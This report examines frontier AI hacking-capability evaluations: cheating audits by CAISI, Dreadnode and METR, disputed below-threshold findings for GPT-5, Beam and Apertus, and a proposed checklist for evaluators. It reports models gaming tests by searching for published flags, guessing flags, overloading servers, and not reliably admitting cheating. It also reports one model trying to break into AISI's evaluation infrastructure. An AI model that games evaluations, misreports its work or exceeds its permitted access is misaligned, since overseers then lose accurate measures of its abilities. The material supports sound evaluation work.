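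*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched the logs of tests it had already run. Three language models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat, the score and the intended solution. Each rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. Knowing the intended solution helped the reviewing models considerably, because challenge designers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate solution can look suspicious.

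On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of logs. GPT-5 succeeded three times and o3 once, by finding published solutions online. Every model CAISI checked for flag guessing also tried it at least once, without success.

The rate was higher, 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark of real web-application flaws. In some tasks, the model had to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead sent one server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. Overloading a server is a real form of attack, but it doesn't show that the model can exploit the specified flaw.

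Kouremetis and colleagues reported a far higher rate of cheating on Cybench in July 2026. They gave 22 models from seven developers one attempt at each of 23 medium-difficulty tasks with each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating, the second prohibited it, and the third also threatened automatic failure. With the baseline prompt, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts and cheated in 78 of those passes, or 37.1%. Only one of the 22 never tried to cheat. Nearly all the cheating involved searching the web.

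The gap between 0.3% and 37.1% comes partly from different denominators. CAISI divided the number of successful cheats by all its logs, including failed runs, while Dreadnode divided by passes. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's figure is 78 ÷ 506, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's. Other differences between the audits probably explain much of the rest.

| | CAISI | Dreadnode |
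|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 40 Cybench challenges | 23 challenges of medium difficulty |
| Models | Mostly older ones, with GPT-5 among the newest | Mostly newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Internet access | Through the shell and Python | Also through dedicated tools for searching the web and reading pages |
| What counts as a cheated pass | Cheating led directly to the solution | The model passed and had looked for a published solution or hidden flag |

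CAISI calls its figure a lower bound because its reviewers may have missed cases. Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that earlier evaluators' default instructions may have suppressed cheating. Such instructions are unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench prompts did not prohibit looking up flags and walkthroughs.

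Dreadnode and CAISI define a cheated pass differently. Suppose a model searches for a published solution, finds nothing useful and then breaks the cipher itself. Dreadnode would count this as a cheated pass, while CAISI would not. Dreadnode's figure therefore measures how often models looked for a shortcut before passing, not how many passes were beyond their ability.

The results with the second prompt, which prohibited cheating, suggest that the models could have earned many of their cheated passes honestly. Excluding Grok 4.20, whose runs with that prompt were invalid, the remaining 21 models passed 205 attempts with the baseline prompt and 204 with the second. Cheated passes fell from 75 to 30, while honest passes rose from 130 to 174. GPT-5.4 went from ten passes, two of them honest, to 11, nine of them honest. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without cheating, although Kouremetis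 and colleagues describe its original score as inflated fivefold.

A single model's cheating rate also varies with the setup. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found that every model it checked had tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. In Dreadnode's test, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks with the baseline prompt and on 8.7% with the most severe prompt. AISI's tasks set rules and limit what the model may attack, so a rate below Dreadnode's baseline is not surprising.

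Evaluators can't replace these audits by asking the model whether it cheated. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating, and that they described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Four of the developers that Kouremetis and colleagues studied test for hacking ability, and none of their published reports described checking those results for cheating.

### METR's correction for GPT-5.4

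METR checks for cheating, and its standard rule is to count a cheated run as a failure. That rule cut its GPT-5.4 estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. The news site gentic.news gives the lower figure as 5.7 hours and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12. GPT-5.4 therefore looked either slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 or half as good, depending on how cheated runs were counted.

To find these cases, METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR makes six attempts at each task, so this work covers about 1,000 runs, which is partly why an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

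Counting a cheated run as a failure makes sense for measuring what the model has demonstrated. But the model might have succeeded without cheating, so 6 hours may be too low. Thirteen hours is probably too high, because that figure comes from counting every successful cheat as a success.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated can remove the most important evidence. When METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data on several of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the same runs as failures gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which was narrower only because METR assumed the result on the tasks where the model had cheated. Re-running those tasks without the loophole would provide the missing evidence.

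### How preventing one error can cause the other

Cutting off the internet to prevent cheating also removes resources that models use to complete tasks. In CAISI's logs, models used the internet most often to install software. On hacking tasks they also consulted documentation and, for some cryptography challenges, a database of factorised numbers. CAISI decided to keep package installation and a list of approved sites available in its hacking tests, but to take its coding tests fully offline.

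A badly written rule can have a similar effect. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt told models to use only the files provided and not to look up additional details of a vulnerability. CAISI later decided that downloading the target's source code was reasonable, since human researchers often do so, and now explicitly permits it. Under the old rule, an obedient model would have gone without the code, while a less obedient one could have downloaded it and scored higher.

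Harness faults can also encourage cheating. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, making it unsolvable. The model kept trying, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. If it had succeeded and produced the flag, the score would have shown a success on a task that no model could have solved legitimately.

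### When the two errors cancel

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and a model has the skill to solve 60. A quarter of the target servers never start, which blocks 15 tasks the model could have solved and 10 it could not. The model solves the other 45 tasks within its ability. It also finds published flags for 12 tasks beyond its ability, so its recorded score is 57.

| Correction | Score | Result |
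|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | Above the threshold |
| Remove the cheated passes | 45 | Below the threshold |
| Repair the servers | 72 | Above the threshold |
| Do both | 60 | Above the threshold |

The recorded score of 57 is only three points below the true score of 60, although 27 of the 100 results are wrong. Evaluators who looked only for cheating would correctly remove the 12 false successes but then wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. Evaluators who only repaired the servers would overestimate the model by 12 points. If evaluators blocked the internet in the next round of tests without repairing the servers, the model's score would fall by 12 points even though its ability had not changed.

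Claude Opus 4.8 showed a similar pattern in Dreadnode's test. With the baseline prompt, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks but cheated on 11 of them. An audit that removed those 11 passes would leave eight, or 35% of the tasks. When the prompt prohibited cheating, the model solved 20 tasks, or 87%, all without cheating.

Since the model failed only three tasks with that prompt, it must have honestly solved at least eight of the 11 it had previously cheated on and at least one of the four it had previously failed. The baseline score of 19 was close to the later 20, even though most of the baseline passes were not evidence of skill. That evidence was missing because the model looked for shortcuts and the setup allowed them, not because servers were broken.

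The true number is uncertain, because Dreadnode ran each task only once per prompt and estimates that chance can shift a model's total by about four tasks. With the most severe prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 14 tasks, again without cheating. If the threshold were half the tasks, both scores achieved without cheating would put the model above it, while the baseline score with the cheated passes removed would put it well below.

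## Published below-threshold findings and the objections to them

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model was below the High threshold in cybersecurity. Eight days later, a security company said the model was much better at hacking than OpenAI's tests suggested. Since then, Reflection has published below-threshold findings for its model Beam, and a group of Swiss institutions has done the same for Apertus 1.5, both with a visible weak point in the test setup.

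### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two reasoning models, GPT-5-thinking and the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI gave them more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges in the same kind of Linux setup it later used for GPT-5.3-Codex. It ran each challenge 16 times and scored the models on whether they succeeded within 12 attempts. Both did about as well as o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

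OpenAI also ran five cyber range scenarios 30 times each. GPT-5-thinking solved none of them unaided. When OpenAI gave it a rough plan as a hint, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. The smaller model did better, solving one scenario twice without help and four of the five with hints.

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5-thinking on its own challenges with a limit of 50 turns. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not meet the High threshold.

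Some details of these tests suggest that the setup affected the scores. A smaller model beat GPT-5-thinking on the ranges, and OpenAI thinks this is probably because GPT-5-thinking typically made shorter runs. If it stopped with budget left, that would be a spurious failure under METR's guidelines, and a prompt to continue might have raised the score.

The number of attempts also affected the results. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed one scenario in all 16 attempts for its system card, but solved it once when OpenAI later gave it 30 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

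The hints provide some evidence in OpenAI's favour. If a model solves a scenario when given a rough plan, the scenario works, and the model's failures without the plan are more likely to come from poor planning than from a broken target. This applies to four of the five scenarios. OpenAI reports no success by either GPT-5 model on the fifth. In earlier releases, OpenAI also gave models the full solution code, which is a simple way to check that a scenario works. It dropped this condition because the task was too easy, although three of the five scenarios were new.

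The same document describes a more careful treatment of failures. METR, which tested GPT-5-thinking on software tasks, classified the failed runs and identified at least seven tasks where it was confident the model's failures were real. OpenAI describes no such classification for the hacking tests.

### XBOW's objection

XBOW sells an automated penetration tester, which attacks software with the owner's permission to find flaws in it. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 15 August 2025) reports the results of putting GPT-5 into this system.

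XBOW kept its harness and changed the model, replacing a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini with GPT-5. It did not compare GPT-5 in a plain harness with GPT-5 in XBOW's harness, as the title might suggest.

| Measure, in XBOW's harness | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other setup's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
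| Median iterations needed to craft an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives in tests for reading protected files | 18% | 0% |

The benchmark score rose by a factor of only about 1.4. The doubling comes mainly from live targets, because the agent broke into nearly twice as many of them with GPT-5 in the same time. XBOW allowed much less time than a full penetration test, so part of this gain may come from speed. Some successes may also be false. XBOW's checking program occasionally accepted non-working exploits from GPT-5 for cross-site scripting, a common type of web flaw, and de Moor and Ziegler don't say how many of these the totals include.

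Neither company ran GPT-5 in both harnesses on the same tasks, so their results don't show how much OpenAI's harness held the model back. XBOW looks for flaws in web applications, while OpenAI's challenges included cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs. XBOW also has a commercial interest in showing that a model needs a platform like its own.

The comparison between models strengthens the objection. GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 in OpenAI's tests. De Moor and Ziegler write that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", whereas GPT-5 gave their system its largest gain so far. They publish no score for o3, but Irregular also found GPT-5 clearly better. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed, including one that required impersonating a server and intercepting another machine's connection. Two outside testers saw progress that did not appear in OpenAI's tests, which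 suggests that those tests did not elicit GPT-5's full capability or did not cover the skills that had improved.

Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes runs in which the model found the right approach but did not follow it, sometimes because it doubted it would work. XBOW's system has a coordinator that ranks leads, assigns them to specialised agents and returns to each target several times. Abandoning good ideas would probably hurt a model's results less in a harness like this than in a single unguided run.

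XBOW and OpenAI disagree less than the title implies. De Moor and Ziegler say they are "not disputing" OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI had already written that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because a better harness could raise them substantially. It remains unclear whether a lower bound was enough to place the model below High.

### Why the objection does not put GPT-5 over the threshold

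Irregular had judged GPT-5 on two abilities: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. XBOW's results don't bear on the first, because its agents look for individual flaws in web applications rather than a route through a company's network.

XBOW's results do bear on the second, since XBOW attacked live production systems. But XBOW's system had already found flaws in live targets with Sonnet and Gemini. If that were enough for High, those older models would have crossed the threshold too. GPT-5 made XBOW's system faster and more thorough, but XBOW's figures don't show that this removed a bottleneck for attackers. Part of the ability also comes from the system itself, which XBOW's security experts built and keep improving.

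GPT-5 was also a long way from passing OpenAI's range tests. Doubling success rates would raise the smaller model's from 2 in 30 to 4 in 30 on the one scenario it solved unaided, and would not change any rate of zero. This is only partly reassuring, because a better harness can raise a score that starts near zero, as Project Naptime did. OpenAI's finding was reasonable, but its published tests could not rule out that GPT-5 would solve the ranges in a much stronger harness.

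OpenAI could have treated GPT-5-thinking as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In the same system card, it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It did not start making precautionary High classifications in cybersecurity until 2026.

### Beam's Limited rating

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, and rated its cyber risk "Limited". According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this means the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The standard is partly relative, so a capable model can meet it if equally capable ones are already available.

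Reflection ran Beam on 50 private challenges from Irregular. Forty tested single skills, and ten were long attacks from a set called CyScenarioBench. Beam worked in an offline sandbox with standard security tools and could issue up to 1,000 commands, so it could take far more steps than GPT-5, which had 50 turns in Irregular's tests. Reflection used its own harness, Mirror, which it had not tuned for security work.

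| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by Beam | Solved by the models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 | All or nearly all, for most models |
| Medium | 21 | About half | Roughly half to two thirds |
| Hard | 14 | The second-highest number | One to six |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | Only one model solved it |

The two best models solved 31 of the 50 challenges. The figures in the table put Beam's total in the low or middle twenties.

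Reflection says that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation", but Beam failed 5 of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the other models solved nearly all 14. Beam also did better than nearly all of the other models on the hard challenges. A simple lack of skill would not normally produce this pattern, but refusals, faulty tool calls or a poor fit with the harness might.

Other parts of the report make these explanations plausible. Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful hacking requests, and Beam refused 4.9% of one set of advanced biology questions, the second-highest rate among 13 models. In a biology test with tools, Beam ran out of time on 2 of its 30 attempts after repeatedly sending tool calls with incorrect arguments, and Reflection excluded both from the score. Reflection also corrected a formatting fault in three biology tests, where some models had copied a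 dollar sign from the answer template and lost credit for otherwise clear answers. Its account of the hacking tests doesn't mention any comparable corrections, a count of refusals or a review of failed transcripts.

Even if Reflection counted all five failures on the easy challenges as successes, Beam's total would rise to at most about 31, level with the best models in the comparison. A relative standard would still permit a Limited rating.

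The long attacks are a bigger source of doubt. Reflection acknowledges that the score depends on the harness as much as on the model and that a stronger harness would probably raise it. It keeps the rating partly because performance drops sharply between the medium and hard challenges, and because Beam is far from able to carry out a difficult intrusion on its own. It also considers the harness unlikely to explain the failures on CyScenarioBench, since those challenges are long and complex.

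That last argument is weak, because a poor harness also hurts performance most on long tasks. A model without the necessary skill and a capable model in a poor harness would both do much worse as the tasks got longer.

A separate evaluation by Irregular gives Reflection's finding better support. Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% across categories, and it completed none of the end-to-end scenarios. GPT-5-thinking had averaged 35% to 51% on Irregular's challenges 15 months earlier, though the two sets of challenges may differ. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially change the threat. Reflection doesn't say which harness Irregular used. If it was Irregular's own, the result is evidence that Mirror was not the main obstacle to Beam's performance.

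The strongest reason for the rating is the comparison with other models. Reflection found that Beam outperformed every Western open-weight model it tested but not the leading open-weight models overall, so attackers could already download a better model. Testing all the models in the same harness can distort the comparison, but Reflection's own harness is more likely to favour Beam than its rivals. Reflection also says an open release benefits defenders, and that benefit doesn't depend on the test setup.

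The phrase "in its tested form" matters more for Beam than for GPT-5, because anyone can download and fine-tune Beam, and Reflection promotes it as a base for fine-tuning. Reflection kept exploit collections and malware code out of the training data, but outsiders can fine-tune the model on such material. The report describes no test of a version fine-tuned for hacking. The results therefore support the claim that Beam adds little to what attackers already have, but they are weaker evidence that Beam's abilities are "clearly bounded".

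### Apertus 1.5 and structured output

Apertus is a family of models from a project led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Version 1.5, from October 2026, comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes. The project publishes the training data and methods as well as the weights.

Before Apertus v1.5 was released, the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested the models' hacking ability. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) briefly summarises the company's findings that the models were of limited use to an attacker and significantly below other common open-weight models. They also had "insufficient structured output compliance to allow for offensive automation", meaning that they did not keep to required formats well enough for software to carry out their instructions. The project's safety team saw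 no reason to block the release. The summary gives no scores and doesn't describe the tasks or the harness.

A model that often breaks the required format will fail at automated attacks even when it can identify the right steps. This is a real weakness of the model as released, but an attacker may be able to fix it.

Xu and colleagues write that later training can remove a model's refusals, so evaluators have to measure dangerous ability separately from refusals. The project therefore gave outside testers versions that it had altered to stop them refusing. Later training can also change how well a model follows a format, so evaluators should separate formatting weaknesses from dangerous ability too.

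The table shows how much this ability changed during training, using the project's own scores on BFCL v3, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

| Model after each training stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 32.2% | 43.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 39.8% | 43.5% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 52.9% | 56.0% |
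| Training on the project's charter of principles | 48.2% | Not applied |

The larger model gained almost 13 points after its initial fine-tuning, nearly all of them in one stage. The improvement over the previous version was even greater on some tasks. On requests that required several function calls at once, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 24% in version 1.0 to 87.5% in version 1.5. An attacker with a smaller budget might not match these gains, but teaching a model a format that stays the same in every run is a narrow task.

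The larger model was already close to its peers on the benchmark's single-turn tasks, scoring 70.1% against 71.6% for Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size. Orange Cyberdefense may have found problems in longer runs, or mainly in the smaller model, and the summary doesn't separate the two models. The larger model got 93.3% of the simplest calls right. At that rate, only about 25% of 20-call runs would be free of mistakes (0.933²⁰), though clear error messages would let the model correct some mistakes.

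Attackers may not need to train the model, because a harness can restrict its output to a fixed format. This restriction helped Palisade's InterCode-CTF agent more than any other single harness feature Palisade tested. It ensures that a command is well formed, but not that it is the right command. Nobody has reported trying it on Apertus in a hacking test, so the size of the gain for Apertus is unknown.

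The formatting weakness is therefore a poor reason to expect Apertus to stay harmless. The tester also found that the models were well behind comparable open-weight ones, which is a better reason for releasing them, because an attacker would gain little by choosing Apertus. Xu and colleagues likewise regard limited capability as the main defence against misuse. But if the tester's tasks required automated tool calls, the formatting errors would also have made the models look less useful, and correcting the errors would narrow the gap between Apertus and the other models.

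### Anthropic's admission in 2024

Anthropic found under-elicitation in its own tests when it reviewed the first year of its safety policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says the company might have got "slightly better" performance on some evaluations with standard techniques such as chain-of-thought, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, where evaluators take the best of several attempts. METR's guidelines include written reasoning in the minimum for a harness.

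Anthropic doesn't identify the evaluations. The two thresholds in its revised policy concerned weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, not hacking. Anthropic concluded that the shortfall posed minimal risk because its models were still far enough from the thresholds.

A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team described the problem in stronger terms in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Other commenters had doubted the company's statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The employee replied that "there was significant under-elicitation", but that the models were unlikely to have crossed the thresholds even with better elicitation. The two accounts differ on how much ability the tests missed, but in both the margin was large enough for the below-threshold finding to hold.

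Whether a below-threshold finding holds depends on how much the techniques missing from the test would have added, which can be a lot. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, taking the best of ten attempts raises its success rate to about 65%. The effect would be much smaller on a test that already allows retries, such as one of Anthropic's autonomy tests, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

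Anthropic also set warning scores, which it called "yellow lines", below the level at which a model would have the dangerous ability. This gave it a buffer against under-elicitation. Anthropic did not publish a re-run with the missing techniques alongside the admission, so outsiders could not compare the shortfall with the buffer.

The changes that followed were mostly procedural. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance. It also said it would stress-test its assessment methods internally and ask outside experts for feedback. The original policy had already called for tests close to Anthropic's best elicitation techniques, and the company had not met that requirement.

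### How well the evidence supports each finding

All four developers relied on some kind of margin. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on how far their models were from a dangerous level of ability, while Reflection and the Apertus project relied more on the availability of stronger open-weight models.

| Finding | Main doubt about the setup | Best reason to accept the finding | What the evidence leaves open |
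|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 below High | GPT-5-thinking made short runs, and outside testers saw progress that OpenAI's tests missed | GPT-5-thinking solved no cyber range scenario unaided | Whether a much stronger harness would have solved the ranges |
| Beam rated Limited | Reflection had not tuned the harness for security, and Beam failed easy challenges that most other models solved | Stronger open-weight models were already available | How Beam would do on long attacks in a better harness or after fine-tuning |
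| Apertus 1.5 safe to release | Formatting errors may have hidden some of the models' skill | The tester found the models well behind other open-weight ones | How much of that gap would remain with the formatting corrected |
| Anthropic's models in 2024 below its thresholds | Some tests lacked standard elicitation techniques | Anthropic judged its models to be far from the thresholds | How much the missing techniques would have raised the scores |

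## What evaluators should check before a below-threshold finding

Developers write most of the rules for below-threshold findings, and those rules let them decide how thoroughly to check a test setup for faults. The most specific advice about tools, budgets and failed runs is in non-binding documents.

### Binding duties and advice

The current version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, although the Frontier Model Forum's list of members' thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, had an Anthropic entry for destructive hacking. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has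 passed a threshold.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between current models and a threshold. Anthropic then replaced both numbers with general requirements to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

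The remaining duties are mainly about reporting. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evaluations, their results and its reasoning, and to showing the full text to at least 200 employees. It has to bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. The reviewer assesses the report's reasoning and evidence but doesn't have to rerun any tests.

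One of the two criteria for Critical in the second version of OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. A test without suitable tools therefore can't show that a model falls short of that criterion. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, the framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

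According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". No benchmark score converts directly into expected harm, so the developer has to judge how much harm a given score implies.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes these company documents as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes some of their promises enforceable. Anthropic addresses that law in separate compliance documents, so those are the texts to check for its legal duties, rather than its voluntary policy.

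The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out more specific commitments for developers that choose to sign it, and they can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to minimise under-elicitation, to draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could, and to test the model with tools that match those it will have in use. Their safety margins must allow for ability that the tests may have missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it meets the code, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law.

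The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing a threshold decision on several evaluations, because a single one is unlikely to settle it, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. In its report, the Forum describes giving agents direct access to a command line and to software for writing exploits, and notes that developers do this in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Developers often test a model before adding safety measures, after adding them, and as close to release as possible. The last round can catch a bug that appeared late in development.

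In the United States, CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts whenever evaluators add a benchmark or test a new model, and publishing the test configuration even when the transcripts must stay private. CAISI itself had been running one coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had published. OpenAI's advisory playbook for outside evaluators also recommends that reports list the turns, tokens, retries and running time the model had.

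### A sequence of checks

The cases in earlier sections suggest a procedure for evaluators, although none sets one out in full. The table starts with checks that need little or no extra model time, so evaluators can stop as soon as one overturns the finding, before running those that need more.

| Check | Fault it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run a reference solution through the model's own tool interface | Dead targets, missing files, wrong answer keys and garbled commands | Writing a working solution for every task |
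| Run a known stronger model as a positive control | A setup in which even a capable model fails | A second set of runs and stricter isolation |
| Count tool errors, time-outs and missing programs | Sparse toolkits, hung programs and unstable servers | A short script, if the harness logs every call |
| Read the failed runs | Refusals, early stopping and faults without an error message | Expert time, partly replaceable by language models |
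| Repair the faults and re-run the affected attempts | Failures that evaluators had wrongly blamed on the model | Engineering time and new runs |
| Test in a second harness | A poor fit between the model and the harness | Setup work and another set of runs |
| Raise the budget until scores level off | Limits that stop a productive run | Model time, which can exceed the cost of all the earlier checks |
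| Ask an outside team to beat the result | Blind spots that the first team shares | Weeks of work and wider access to an unguarded model |
| State a safety margin | Bad luck in the test and improvements made after it | Stronger safeguards on some models that don't need them |

A reference solution is a script or set of commands known to solve the task. Evaluators should send each command as a tool call in the format the model has to use, and submit the flag the same way. If they run the script directly in the sandbox, they won't notice if the harness turns line breaks into ordinary characters. CAISI, which also uses reference solutions to look for cheating, suggests that benchmark developers supply them in a consistent, machine-readable format. Developers have to keep the solutions out of the agent's reach and out of training data, such as by sharing them only on request.

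A working reference solution shows that the task can be solved in at least one way. The model may try a different approach that needs a program the solution never calls, so the later checks are still necessary.

The positive control is a model that has already done well on similar tasks. If it also fails, evaluators should suspect the setup before either model. If it succeeds, the targets and the scoring work, as the Astra models' successes showed for the Zero Energy range. But a strong model may write a substitute for a missing program, hiding a fault that would stop a weaker model. It may also suit the harness better, as GPT-6 Astra suited PI better than Claude Opus 5 did. A developer testing the strongest model available has no stronger one to use as a control, but it can run an older model and check whether the score matches earlier results. That would at least reveal a recent fault.

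Errors are easy to count, but evaluators can learn little from the total alone because models recover from many of them. Evaluators can learn more by listing the programs that the model called and did not find, and by comparing the rate of time-outs in failed and successful runs. If calls to a missing program appear only in failed runs, that program is a good candidate for repair. All of this requires logs of individual calls, which the STRIATUM-CTF experiments lacked.

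Reviewers should start with failures on tasks that look easy for the model, such as the unexplained failures behind Beam's rating. CAISI starts with reviewer models that flag too many cases, has people check the flagged cases, and tightens the instructions until most false alarms disappear. When several reviewer models disagree on a case, the cause is often an unclear rule. Evaluators can save the human decisions and test the next version of the reviewer against them. The same reviewers should also check successful runs for cheating.

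When evaluators repair a fault, they should re-run every attempt it affected and no others. If the fault was a missing program and the model still fails once it is installed, its absence was probably not the main obstacle, or at least not the only one.

Evaluators don't need a separate run for each token budget they want to test. Separate runs at 50, 100, 200 and 400 million tokens could use up to 750 million tokens per task. A single run with a limit of 400 million gives nearly the same information, because evaluators can look up how many tokens the model had used when it solved the task. This works if the harness doesn't tell the model its limit and behaves the same way whatever the limit is.

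Only the unsolved tasks need the extra token budget. At AISI's costs for runs with a 50-million-token limit, one more attempt at 24 unsolved tasks would cost about $240 to $1,440. With eight times the token limit, it would cost roughly $1,900 to $11,500 if costs rose in proportion. Before testing, evaluators should define what counts as levelling off, for instance two doublings of the token budget in a row that add no solved tasks.

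Time can be scarcer than money. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

An outside team is useful only if it can run the model, because someone who only reads the developer's account may notice a weak argument but can't find out how the model would perform in a different harness. The team also needs a version of the model without safeguards, the original team's transcripts, and enough time to build a new harness. If it gets only the original harness and a few days, its failure to find the capability adds little evidence that the model is below the threshold.

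The margin has to cover what the other checks leave uncertain, and Anthropic's experience with its sixfold buffer suggests that nobody can calculate that exactly. Evaluators can still state the margin before the test and give their reasons. For a hacking test, they might base it on the number of tasks, the largest gain from past repairs, and the improvement they expect in publicly available harnesses before the next test. Evaluators rely more on judgement as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

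### An invented case

Suppose evaluators give a model one attempt at each of 40 hacking tasks. They decide beforehand that the model reaches the threshold if it solves at least 20 (50%). It solves 16 (40%), so their draft report puts it below the threshold.

The evaluators first run the reference solutions, which fail on three tasks that the model also failed. On two of these tasks the target server never starts, and on the third the harness removes the line breaks from a script. A stronger model then solves 33 of the other 37 tasks, so the rest of the setup seems sound.

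In the error count, the evaluators nevertheless find that the original model called a decompiler that wasn't installed on two failed tasks. The stronger model had written its own substitute, so the positive control did not expose the problem. The evaluators then read the remaining failures and find one more fault, a debugger that waited for input until the attempt ran out of time. The stronger model had avoided this by setting its own time limit.

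The evaluators have now traced six of the 24 failures to faults. Before repairing anything, they can calculate how much the faults might matter.

| Treatment of the six faulty tasks | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 16 of 34 | 47% |
| Count them as solved | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Repair them and run them again | 20 of 40 | 50% |

The 55% means that the faults could have changed the finding, so the evaluators have to repair them. They start the servers, correct the script handling, install the decompiler and change how the harness runs the debugger. The model then solves four of the six repaired tasks. This raises its score to 20 of 40, which reaches the threshold under the evaluators' rule, so the below-threshold finding no longer holds.

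Re-running these six tasks was fair because something other than the model had blocked the original attempts. The evaluators also have to apply the repairs to any successful attempt the faults affected, and check all 20 successes for cheating. A decision about safeguards shouldn't depend on one task, but here a single success that relied on a published flag would lower the score to 19 and put the model back below the threshold.

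The first score would have been weak support for the draft finding even if every server had worked, because of sampling error. The 40 tasks are a sample from a much larger set of possible attacks, and another 40 of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. If the model would solve exactly half of all such tasks in a working setup, it would still solve 16 or fewer of 40 in about 13% of tests by chance alone.

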